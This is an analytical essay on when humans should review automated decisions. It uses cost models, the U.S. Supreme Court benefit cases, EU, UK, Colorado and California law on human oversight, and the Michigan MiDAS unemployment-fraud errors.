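The timing of review should depend mainly on how far the harm can be undone. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a paper on AI agents, sorts effects into reversible, compensable, pausable and irreversible, and argues that the less repairable an action is, the more review it needs beforehand. A wrongful suspension of payments is usually compensable rather than fully reversible, because the person can be paid the arrears but has still gone weeks without the money.

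A system with an undo button may still be unable to reverse a decision fully. According to *Can You Undo It?* (2026), restoring the earlier state requires a record of it, the authority to restore it, a tested method, protection for any work done since, and no irreversible effects outside the system. An office that pays full arrears does not meet the last condition if the claimant's landlord has already evicted her.

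The harm from a wrong decision also grows at different speeds. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models a platform whose algorithm keeps or removes each post immediately, while people review some of the posts later. In this model, a wrong decision does harm in each period when users would still be viewing the post, and correcting it after that achieves nothing. A missed benefit payment, by contrast, may do little harm for a week and a great deal on the day the rent is due.

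The number of cases limits how many decisions an organisation can hold for human review before they take effect. Lykouris and Weng cite 2023 figures showing that Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or 4 million posts per reviewer.

How soon errors become visible also matters. HMRC's problems surfaced about two months after its rollout began. If an office suspends 10,000 payments a month and gets 5% of them wrong, a two-month delay means 1,000 wrongful suspensions before anyone starts looking for the cause.

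### A rule for holding a case

Suppose the same officials read the same cases with equal skill, either before or after the payments stop. They spend the same time, miss the same errors and wrongly overturn the same correct decisions, so these costs roughly cancel out. Two differences remain. Reading afterwards lets harm build up in the cases that officials go on to correct, and reading first delays every case. Holding every case is therefore worth it when:

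**e·d·H > D**

Here *H* is the harm that occurs before a later correction and that the correction cannot repair, and *D* is the average cost of holding one case. With an error rate of 5%, a catch rate of 60% and a cost of €2 per case, *H* must exceed about €67 for holding cases to be worthwhile. Each month, the office spends €20,000 to hold 10,000 cases and spares 300 people the harm.

If the harm that back payments cannot repair grows by €20 a week, it passes €67 after a little more than three weeks. An office that could correct its errors within two weeks should let the suspensions take effect and check them afterwards, but an office that needed six weeks should hold them until they have been checked.

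A cost of €2 is low for a benefit. If the payment is €30 a week and a hold lasts a week, the office pays people who are no longer entitled to the benefit an average of €28.50 per case. If it recovers none of that, *H* must exceed €950. A higher error rate lowers this threshold because there are more errors to catch and fewer people who should not be paid. If 59% of the suspensions were wrong, as at HMRC, the same hold would cost about €12 per case and *H* would have to exceed only about €35.

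The office can also hold only some of the cases. Suppose the riskiest fifth contains 70% of the errors that officials would catch, and holding a case again costs €2:

| Cases held | Errors caught in time | Cost of holding | *H* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 300 | €20,000 | €67 |
| The riskiest 2,000 | 210 | €4,000 | €19 |
| The other 8,000 | 90 | €16,000 | €178 |

The last row shows why €67 is a misleading threshold once the office can rank its cases. If *H* is €100, holding every case saves €10,000 a month compared with holding none, while holding only the riskiest fifth saves €17,000. The office should extend the hold to the other 8,000 cases only if *H* exceeds €178.

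Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, reach a similar conclusion using two cut-offs on a confidence score. The system accepts cases above the upper cut-off, rejects cases below the lower one and sends the rest to a person. Beyond a certain point, widening the gap between the cut-offs brings little benefit.

Confidence measures only how likely an error is, but the office also needs to know how much harm the error would do. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for deciding whether to review a case at all, which resembles that of Saketos and colleagues but allows for errors that reviewers miss. Under this rule, a person should review a case if the chance that the decision is right is below 1 − r − c/L, where *r* is the chance of an error remaining after review,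 *c* is the cost of the review and *L* is the loss from an error. If a review costs €5 and leaves a 2% chance of error, the cut-off is 93% when an error costs €100 and 97.5% when it costs €1,000. An office that uses one confidence threshold for every kind of payment will therefore review too many small top-ups or too few payments that are someone's only income.

### Where the rule breaks down

Officials may not review decisions equally well before and after they take effect. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GoEX* that people often find it easier to judge an AI agent's action after seeing the result than to read its code beforehand. They would let the agent act first if the user can undo the action or has limited the damage it could do. This makes sense for a program whose effects are hard to predict. But an official reviewing a suspension of benefits sees much the same file before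 and after it takes effect, although a claimant's complaint may add evidence.

Often the real alternative to a hold is to wait for appeals, which corrected only 40 of the 500 errors in the earlier example. Officials who read every file first would catch 260 more. If reading a file costs €5, the review and the delay together cost €70,000 a month. Leaving aside the correct suspensions that officials block by mistake, the hold is worthwhile if a wrongful suspension that is never corrected does more than about €269 of harm. The comparison no longer depends mainly on how much harm builds up before a correction, because most of the errors are never corrected.

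The cost of a hold also varies. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a standard result from queueing theory that the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the time that reviewers are busy. That factor is 4 when reviewers are busy 80% of the time and 19 at 95%. If the cost of a hold is proportional to the wait, a hold that costs €2 at 80% costs €9.50 at 95%, and the threshold for *H* rises from €67 to about €317.

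As in Saketos and colleagues' model, a longer queue also means fewer cases get checked. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, reviewers examine drafts with more than an 11% chance of error. When risky drafts become more common, the queue gets longer and reviewers examine only those above 33%. Scrutiny therefore falls when there are more errors to catch, even though no one in the model is lazy or biased.

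Skipping reviews saves less time than it seems to, because some errors lead to complaints that the same staff have to handle. In another example, an AI-assisted case takes an average of 0.85 hours of human time, including time spent on complaints, compared with an hour for a fully manual case. But the few cases that come back take so long that waiting times are longer with AI unless a fully manual team would be busy more than about 76% of the time.

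The rule also assumes a fixed error rate, but the tennis officials whom Almog and colleagues studied seem to have changed their calls once players could challenge them. And it treats each error as separate, though an AI agent that misreads one document may carry the mistake into its next ten actions. In the economic model in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, such spreading errors can make it best to review some actions and not others, even when a single action does less harm than a review costs. According to the book, nobody has measured how much harm an unreviewed action does, or how far errors spread, for agents in real use. An office that applies the rule has to guess *H*, and should check whether its decision would change if the guess were wrong by half.

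### How many decisions are worth automating

So far the algorithm has made a fixed number of decisions. Mateos-Garcia (2017), in *To Err is Algorithm*, asks how many it should make when people have to supervise it. His example, set out in Robohub's *To err is algorithm* (2017), is a company that matches adverts with online videos. The algorithm is right with probability *a*. A right decision earns *r*, and an uncorrected error costs *p*. Supervisors check a share *k* of the decisions and fix every error they see, at a cost of c(k) per decision made. Turning an error into a right decision both avoids the penalty and earns the reward, so supervision is worth paying for when:

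**(r + p)(1 − a)k > c(k)**

Mateos-Garcia then lets the company make more decisions. He assumes that accuracy falls, because the cases become more unusual and people learn to game the algorithm. Costs also rise, because supervisors have to check decisions one at a time, while one improvement by a data scientist applies to millions of them. Supervision therefore takes up a growing share of the wage bill. The company should stop expanding when one more decision costs as much as it is worth.

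In the following example, a correct decision earns €1, an uncorrected error costs €20 and supervisors check half the decisions. Each check costs €0.40 at first, then €0.80 and finally €1 as the operation becomes harder to run.

| Batch of 1,000 decisions | Wrong at first | Value after corrections | Cost of checking | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2% | €790 | €200 | €590 |
| Later | 5% | €475 | €400 | €75 |
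| Last | 6% | €370 | €500 | −€130 |

Checking is worthwhile even in the last batch, which would lose €260 without it, but the company would do better not to let the algorithm make those decisions. Mateos-Garcia thinks YouTube reached this point in 2017, when it stopped placing adverts on videos from the least-watched part of its catalogue, where a good match earned little and a bad one could be embarrassing.

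The limit depends on his assumption that accuracy eventually falls, which he describes as his prior belief. If an algorithm kept improving as it grew, there would be no such limit unless the cost of supervision rose fast enough. He also assumes that supervisors are never wrong, which overstates the value of each check. He recommends some supervision even where single errors seem to do little harm, because the harm may be hidden or delayed. YouTube, for example, learned how much its bad matches mattered only when brands found their adverts next to hate videos.

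### Two Supreme Court cases on stopping benefits

American courts faced the same choice decades before benefits offices used machine learning. *Goldberg v. Kelly*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1970, concerned how New York City stopped welfare payments. A caseworker first discussed any doubts with the recipient, and a supervisor had to agree to stop the aid. The recipient then had seven days to request a review by a more senior official and could send a written statement. If that official also agreed, the aid stopped at once. Recipients could get a full hearing only afterwards, and anyone who won received the missed payments.

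The Court held that this was not enough. Recipients had to be able to speak to the decision-maker and question witnesses before their aid stopped, because a wrongful termination could take away "the very means by which to live while he waits". Someone who has to spend the day finding food is also less able to pursue an appeal. In terms of the timing rule, the harm grows during the wait and makes a later review less likely to correct it.

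The majority accepted that the state would pay some people who were not entitled to the money, and would probably never get it back. Justice Black objected in dissent that the government would have to go on paying money it had never owed, even to people who had committed fraud. The majority also acknowledged cases in which officials may act first and hold a hearing later because waiting would endanger the public, such as when they seize food unfit to eat.

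Six years later, the Court reached the opposite result for disability benefits in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reproduces. Eldridge had filled in a questionnaire about his health, received a letter explaining why the agency thought his disability had ended, and replied in writing. The agency then stopped his benefits without a hearing. The Court weighed three factors:

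1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk of a wrongful decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of extra safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

These correspond loosely to *H*, to *e* and *d*, and to *D* plus the cost of the hearings, although the Court did not quantify any of them and said that it could not decide the matter on money alone. It reasoned that disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so losing them would leave fewer people destitute. The decisions also rested mainly on medical reports, and a hearing was less likely to correct a mistake in those than a mistake about someone's honesty.

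The parties disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Of the people who appealed after the agency reconsidered their case and turned them down again, 58.6% won. The agency or a later hearing reversed 12.2% of all terminations, or 3.3% excluding reversals at reconsideration. None of these figures is the agency's error rate, for the same reasons that the success rate of appeals is not the algorithm's error rate. The Court treated such statistics as relevant but not decisive, partly because claimants could add new evidence at each stage.

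The decision after a hearing came more than a year after the benefits stopped. If each week without benefits did €20 of harm that back pay could not repair, *H* would be over €1,000. But if the agency had kept paying until the hearing, it would also have spent more than a year paying people who were not entitled to benefits. Slow hearings increase both the harm of acting first and the cost of waiting, so faster hearings help whichever the agency chooses.

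In both cases, officials had looked at the file and invited a written reply before they stopped payments. The dispute was over how thorough that review had to be, and *Mathews* allowed a short check on paper before payments stopped, with a fuller hearing later.

### Combining holds and later checks

One combination is to hold decisions against people for review and release decisions in their favour immediately. *AllotNet* covers only the first half, with a rule that a system may not reject anyone on its own. The paper's reason is that technology should change work slowly where a mistake would deprive someone of aid. In *The human-review queue is the next digital divide*, do Nascimento proposes a similar rule for public services. When a system refers a case to a person, benefits should continue and deadlines should pause until that person has reviewed it, unless public safety requires immediate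 action. The agency would then bear the consequences of its uncertainty. Without such a rule, people with irregular incomes or unusual documents may wait longest, because an algorithm is least likely to recognise their cases.

The drawback is that nobody checks favourable decisions before the money goes out. An office that uses this arrangement must audit its approvals at random and accept that it may not recover some wrongful payments.

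Another combination starts with forward review and moves to audits, because nobody knows the error rate at launch. If *H* is €100, holding every case is worth it as long as more than about 3.3% of the proposals are wrong. The office can hold everything for the first month, then let decisions take effect once it is confident that the error rate is lower. A random audit that finds no errors in 299 cases would be enough. The office can reinstate the hold if later audits find too many errors. Factory inspectors have long used a similar rule, moving to stricter sampling when two of any five consecutive batches fail.

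The hold should also return when the data or the rules change. HMRC used payroll records in its pilot but dropped them for the rollout, so the pilot was a poor guide to how often the new process would be wrong.

Do Nascimento suggests a 30-day trial before launch, in which the agency runs the system on past cases, or on current ones without acting on its output, and measures how long the review queue would get. The agency then sets a maximum waiting time and decides in advance whether to add staff, change the threshold or pause the automation if waits exceed it.

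Automatic release with a veto window limits the delay. The window must be longer than a competent reviewer needs, a condition Ghanem sets for relying on human approval. It must also allow for the time cases spend in the queue. If officials reach only 80% of the cases before the window closes, their catch rate across all cases falls from 60% to 48%, and *H* must exceed €83 instead of €67 to justify the same €2 delay. The office should also let the riskiest cases lapse, rather than take effect, if nobody has read them.

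Organisations can also limit the damage a decision system can do before the first check. Patil and colleagues give the example of letting an AI assistant read a user's email but not send any. A benefits office could suspend 200 payments, telephone all the claimants and continue only if few of the suspensions were wrong. At HMRC's error rate, the office would find about 118 mistakes before suspending anyone else.

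### Fast decisions that nobody can undo

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that last-moment human approval is least reliable when a mistake would kill someone, which is also when the timing rule seems to favour a human check most strongly. He imagines soldiers who know only that a reported threat involves a white van. If the driver's movements and the time of day help a soldier tell a dangerous van from a harmless one, designers could in principle build those clues into the system. If the situation is too new for the system, Santoro sees no reason to expect a frightened, tired soldier to judge it better.

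He would have commanders decide before deployment how to balance the risk of missing an attacker against the risk of killing civilians. Soldiers would then watch for signs that the whole system was failing instead of approving each strike.

Monitoring may prevent further wrongful strikes, but it cannot bring back the people already killed. Santoro's argument therefore supports more work before deployment rather than a move to backward review. It also assumes that designers will use the clues available to them, and HMRC's designers did not.

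When no later correction is possible, the choice is between forward review and no review of the individual case, so wrongly blocked decisions no longer cancel out. If *M* is the harm from blocking a correct decision, and the cost of the reviewer's time is negligible, review is worth it when:

**e·d·H > D + (1 − e)·f·M**

Suppose 5% of the system's targets are wrong and a hurried reviewer blocks 10% of all targets, right or wrong. Even if the delay does no harm, review helps only if a wrongful strike is more than 19 times as bad as a missed attacker. A reviewer who blocks 60% of the wrong targets and 2% of the right ones is worth having even if a missed attacker is somewhat worse than a wrongful strike. The disagreement is therefore about whether the reviewer has the time and information to tell wrong targets from right ones.

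In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop*, Stanislav Petrov judged a real attack unlikely, partly because the number was so small, and did not approve retaliation. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches. The article warns against drawing too much from one famous case, since nobody hears about the occasions when a warning system correctly raises no alarm.

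Petrov could check the alert against what he knew about how a nuclear war would probably begin, but a soldier with three seconds and the same camera image as the system can't make a similar check. By Ghanem's condition, human approval is the wrong safeguard in that case, and commanders should set limits in advance on what the system may do without approval.

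## What the law requires of review and reviewers

Few laws require an organisation to have a person approve every decision. More often, they impose duties when a decision is made without that approval, so an organisation can avoid those duties by having someone review decisions before they take effect. How easily it can do this depends on how good a review must be to count.

### Review before a decision takes effect

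Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Stopping a benefit has such an effect. The EU's Court of Justice treats the article as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody objects. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the article as a list of the cases in which such decisions are allowed.

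An organisation can also avoid Article 22 by having a person take the decision. European privacy regulators state in their guidance that the person's involvement must be more than "a token gesture" (quoted in Green, 2022, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*). The UK regulator similarly held in its 2020 guidance that a decision still falls under the article if a person merely rubber-stamps it.

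In 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

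Without this ruling, there would have been a gap in the woman's legal protection. The lender could say that a person had made the decision but could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could explain it, would not have made a decision. The Court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score to count as drawing on it "strongly". A high rate of agreement between staff and the algorithm can't settle this alone, since even a flawless official would usually agree with an accurate algorithm. An organisation also needs evidence of what its staff examined besides the score.

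Britain has loosened its version of the rule. Since February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may generally make significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards afterwards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", which writes the regulator's objection to rubber-stamping into law. A benefits office could therefore suspend 10,000 payments without an official reading any of the files, as long as the decisions did not rest on sensitive data and claimants could reach a person.

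California's rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027, set a more detailed test. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) says that they apply only when a business makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A business whose reviewers meet all three conditions is outside the rules, so businesses have a strong reason to claim that their reviewers meet them.

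Colorado removes much of this incentive. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies the duties whenever an algorithm's output "materially influences" an important decision, even if a person makes it. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), an October draft of the state's detailed rules would have presumed such influence if the person saw a score or recommendation and the decision matched it. In that case, even a manager who had interviewed every candidate for promotion would have had to rebut the presumption.

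Canada's government is one of the few that directly require forward review. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal agencies and sorts decisions by likely impact. In the 2021 version that Green quotes, decisions with a high or very high impact need specific points for human intervention, and "the final decision must be made by a human". Lower-impact decisions can be fully automatic. This requirement resembles the timing rule for holding a case, except that it depends on the possible harm and not on how many errors a reviewer would catch.

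The EU's AI Act also contains one strict requirement for forward review, which covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera against a database. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. But two people who separately check the same blurred image may well make the same mistake. EU or national law can also waive the check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, though these are among the areas where a false match can do the most harm.

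### Review on request afterwards

Rights to have a decision reviewed after it takes effect are more common, but they differ in who can use them and what those people get. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, covers online platforms that remove posts or suspend accounts.

| Law | What the person can get | Main limits | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person's intervention, and a chance to give their view and contest the decision | Only for solely automated decisions; if a law authorised the decision, that law sets the safeguards | 2018 |
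| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | The same, plus information about the decision | Only for decisions without meaningful human involvement | February 2026 |
| Digital Services Act | A complaint to the platform, then an outside dispute body | Small platforms are exempt; the outside body cannot bind the platform | February 2024 |
| California's rules | An appeal to someone who can overturn the decision, unless the business let people opt out beforehand | Excludes smaller businesses and some uses in hiring and admissions | January 2027 |
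| Colorado's law | Correction of data and "meaningful human review" | Review only as far as "commercially reasonable" | January 2027, but a court order restricts enforcement |

The Digital Services Act regulates the appeal more closely than the original decision. A platform can remove a post automatically, but it must accept complaints for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise how complaints are handled, and the platform cannot decide them by automated means alone. A user can also go to a certified dispute body, usually free or for a small fee, and the body should normally decide within 90 days. The platform must engage with the body in good faith but can reject its conclusion.

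Colorado requires review only where it is commercially reasonable, and that limit could matter more than the state's definition of a good review. The state adopted its detailed rules on 19 November 2026. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the factors include the potential harm to the consumer, the cost of review, its technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A company that refuses a review must justify the refusal with specific evidence. Weighing harm against cost is sensible, but counting the availability of staff could reward a company for not training reviewers.

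It is also unclear when Colorado can enforce the law, because the AI company xAI has challenged it in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that xAI has 28 days after the rules are adopted to ask the court to block the law. If it does, the state's attorney general cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court decides on the request.

Neither Article 22 nor the Digital Services Act generally suspends a decision while it is under review, though a pause could matter more than the review itself to someone who has lost a benefit. Colorado's October draft would have required companies to pause an adverse decision, where possible, while they corrected a person's data.

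Green objects that rights like these require people to ask for help after a decision has harmed them, and that many lack the means or knowledge to ask. A stronger right to review might help more appeals succeed, but it would not help people who never appeal. In the earlier example, most of the people wrongly suspended never appealed.

### What reviewers must know and be able to do

For high-risk systems, the AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that reviewers can:

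- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system.

Article 26 requires the deployer to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Bauer points out that Article 14 requires a person to be able to override the system but does not require a person to be present. Apart from the check on biometric matches, Article 14 therefore does not specify whether an official should read a file before or after a payment stops. Bauer also reports that, under draft Commission guidelines, adding a person who cannot actually overturn the output does not remove a system from the high-risk category.

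Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It requires the provider to make awareness of automation bias possible. They argue that this places the duty on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the right ones, because the bias arises in the deployer's office and its causes include the reviewer's motivation and how the work is organised. For example, a provider that puts a warning on the screen still can't stop a manager from giving officials two minutes per file.

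Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that a reviewer was biased usually requires knowing the right answer, and for many decisions nobody knows it. Even when the right answer is known, one wrong approval is weak evidence of bias, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake without the system. In the trial with Spanish family doctors, doctors often gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI when they could not see its answer. A regulator would need to compare many decisions made with and without the system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on automation bias, which would at least give regulators something to check against.

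These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include public benefits, hiring, credit and policing. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review.

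The amendment also weakens a broader duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI; now they must take measures to support that knowledge. An office could satisfy the new wording by offering a course, even if its officials did not learn to spot a missing flight record. The separate requirement for competent and trained reviewers of high-risk systems remains, but it applies only from the later dates.

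Colorado's definition of "meaningful human review" is unusually specific. The reviewer must:

- have the authority to approve, change or override the decision;
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training in how to conduct the review;
- not default to the system's output;
- have enough information to understand the output's purpose, limitations, types of input and main factors.

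Requiring primary evidence is probably the most useful part, because the official then has to look at the payslip instead of a better explanation of the score. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the definition covers causal power and most of epistemic access, but much less of self-control and intentions. The definition does not set a minimum time per case, limit production targets or stop the official who made the first decision from reviewing it.

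The Digital Services Act has stronger independence requirements, but only for outside dispute bodies. These bodies must be financially independent of the platforms, and their members' pay must not depend on who wins.

None of these tests specifies what share of errors a reviewer must catch. At a hearing on Colorado's rules in October 2026, people disagreed about whether to judge a review by its independence and quality or by whether it changed the outcome, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). Judging reviews by changed outcomes would be a mistake because it would encourage officials to overturn correct decisions. Green found a similar problem in guidance that treats frequent agreement with the algorithm as a sign that a decision is really automated.

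### Correcting the data and the system

The right to correct data helps only if the data are wrong. Colorado's law lets people correct factual errors but not opinions, predictions or scores. A woman whose return flight is missing from the records could ask a company covered by the law to add it. Someone whose data are accurate but whose score comes from a badly trained model would have nothing to correct and would have to ask for a human review. In the EU, the GDPR gives people a separate right to have inaccurate personal data corrected.

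The AI Act addresses faults in the system itself by requiring deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them and report serious problems, and providers to correct systems that break the rules. Providers of systems that keep learning must also limit biased feedback loops. These duties mostly cover patterns and serious incidents, so a single successful appeal would not necessarily lead anyone to look for other people with the same missing flight.

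Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That may be too short for backward review. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the decision after a hearing came more than a year after the benefits stopped. An office that kept logs for only six months could have deleted the evidence by then. Colorado requires records to be kept for at least three years. It also requires developers to tell their customers about known limitations, how to carry out human review, and any updates likely to affect the results. An official could therefore find out that a new version came into use just before the errors began.

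The Digital Services Act relies partly on publicity. Platforms must publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is and how often it may be wrong, along with the results of complaints. Complaint results have the same limits as other appeal success rates.

Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's new law, and people cannot use it to sue, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before enforcing the law. A company that has wrongly turned down thousands of people may therefore face little legal risk from any one of them.

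### Whether oversight duties assume an ability people lack

Ben Green collected 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human input. He concluded that all three approaches assume, with little evidence, that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong.

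A ban on solely automated decisions is the easiest rule to evade, because an office can add someone who approves everything. Real discretion does not solve the problem if reviewers tend to override outputs they should have accepted, as most judges did in the study by Angelova and colleagues. Under policies that call for meaningful oversight, the reviewer is usually supposed to be free to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and avoid relying on it. Green objects that judges are already free to disagree, that explanations can increase trust in wrong answers, and that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. He adds that checking an algorithm can be harder than doing the original task, particularly if the office bought the algorithm because it predicts better than staff do.

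His second criticism is that oversight makes bad systems look safe. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed poor investigative work, though he himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Disciplining the detective did not explain why the department was using the system.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that this reasoning is contradictory, because if a score may be used only when it doesn't change the sentence, there is no reason to use it.

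Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in two stages before they adopt it. In the first, the agency explains in writing why the algorithm is suitable. Green would rule out some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however accurate the algorithm is. For other uses, the algorithm's role depends on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs. People should decide alone if the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion. The algorithm can decide mostly by itself if it is trustworthy and the decision follows clear rules. In the mixed cases, people should decide alone unless tests show that the algorithm helps them.

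Those tests would start with ordinary people in a laboratory and continue with the staff who would use the system. The agency would have to show that reviewers could do what it expected of them, and keep monitoring them after launch. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would review the report and decide whether to approve the algorithm. Similarly, Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

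The evidence supports Green's demand for testing more strongly than his general pessimism about reviewers. He acknowledges that the child welfare workers in Allegheny County caught many wrong scores. A law could require the kind of independent evidence those workers had, as Colorado's now does. Tests before launch can also mislead if the system later changes, as HMRC's did, so such a change would have to trigger a new approval.

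Green's default of human decisions in mixed cases also has a drawback. It leaves the existing process in place until someone proves that the algorithm helps, even though nobody may have tested that process either. An agency could reduce this problem by first measuring the error rate of its current decisions, which it needs for the comparison anyway.

### Whether people should have a right to a human decision

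Green does not want to abolish human judgement, and he cites scholars on both sides of the dispute over whether people have a right to it. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues against a general right. He considers whether it would make decisions more accurate, whether people need it to take part in decisions and receive reasons for them, and whether automated decisions are too impersonal or harm others. He finds that none of these concerns justifies a general right. People can also be inaccurate, biased and unable to explain themselves. Huq would instead give people a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

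One reply, which Green takes from the computer scientist Reuben Binns, is that justice sometimes requires judging a person's case on its own merits. An algorithm applies what it has learned from other cases, so it can miss a circumstance that nobody thought to record. Crootof and colleagues accept the weaker version of the dignity argument, which also supports this reply.

Statistical calibration does not answer this reply. If a perfectly calibrated algorithm proposes 1,000 suspensions with 95% confidence in each, about 50 people still lose money they are entitled to. A woman among them who can prove that she came home through Dublin needs someone to look at her proof, even though the algorithm estimated its own error rate correctly.

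But a right to a human decision would not necessarily help her either. An official who sees only the travel records has no more evidence that she came home than the algorithm had. If half of the claimants near the border are wrongly suspended, a court order requiring the office to test its accuracy there might help hundreds of people who would never appeal. Huq's right is better suited to faults that affect a group, while a right to human review is better suited to errors that turn up only when the claimant supplies facts nobody else knows. A legislature that adopted only one of these rights would leave the other kind of error without a good remedy.

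## Review in benefits, health insurance, content moderation and software

An algorithm's mistake can lead to a stopped benefit, a refused scan, a deleted post or faulty code. These cases differ in how easily someone can correct the mistake, who looks for it, and whether the system changes afterwards.

| | Who reviews | When | What happens to the system after a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Caseworkers, then tribunals and courts | Before or after money stops, depending on the scheme | Sometimes nothing for years |
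| Health insurance | The insurer's own clinicians, then appeal reviewers | Before the refusal, often very briefly | Insurers rarely publish this |
| Content moderation | The platform's staff, then outside dispute bodies | Mostly after removal | The platform may change its rules or thresholds |
| Software | Other developers and, increasingly, AI reviewers | Before the code goes in, with reversal afterwards | Developers fix the code, but the AI tool that wrote it may not change |

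### Fraud findings in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to decide fraud cases. The agency had good reason to look for overpayments. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after a recession that pushed the state's unemployment rate to 15.3% (University of Michigan, 2024).

Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports that the state later acknowledged failing to have a person check MiDAS's conclusions and automatically adding large fines. The agency took money from people's wages and tax refunds.

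Some of the errors came from missing data. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes a major fault in importing records, which meant the system often accused people without the information it needed. An official with the same incomplete file might also have missed the error, but could have telephoned the claimant.

Accounts differ on how often MiDAS was wrong. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that MiDAS produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases between October 2013 and August 2015, and that a first state review found 93% of them to be errors. But InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* applies the 93% only to findings that no person had reviewed, and reports that the state had by then confirmed more than 20,000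 false findings out of about 50,000.

The narrower reading fits the other figures better. If 22,000 of the 50,000 cases had no human review, an error rate of 93% would make about 20,500 of them false. Crootof and colleagues give a rate of 44% for cases with a human reviewer, which would make about 12,300 of the other 28,000 false. The total would be nearly 33,000, close to the 35,000 or more reversals that InsuranceNewsNet says were expected from the settlement.

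Appeals were a poor way to find these mistakes. In 2014 the agency failed to give accused people adequate notice, so many could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Only 8% of the appeals filed ended with the fraud finding upheld. The article calls this a 92% error rate, although the outcomes of appeals cannot establish the error rate for all fraud findings. Still, so many successful appeals gave the agency ample reason to stop and check the rest of its findings.

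MiDAS also searched claims going back as far as 2007, so a claimant might have needed payslips from a job she had left six years earlier.

Claimants sued in 2015, and the state agreed in October 2022 to pay $20 million. According to a report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, MiDAS accused about 40,000 people, of whom about 8,100 were on the list for a share of this money. They would get about $2,500 each on average, before lawyers' fees and in addition to earlier refunds. A 2019 court ruling had limited the case to people from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022), so anyone whose money it first took before then could not claim a share, however large the loss.

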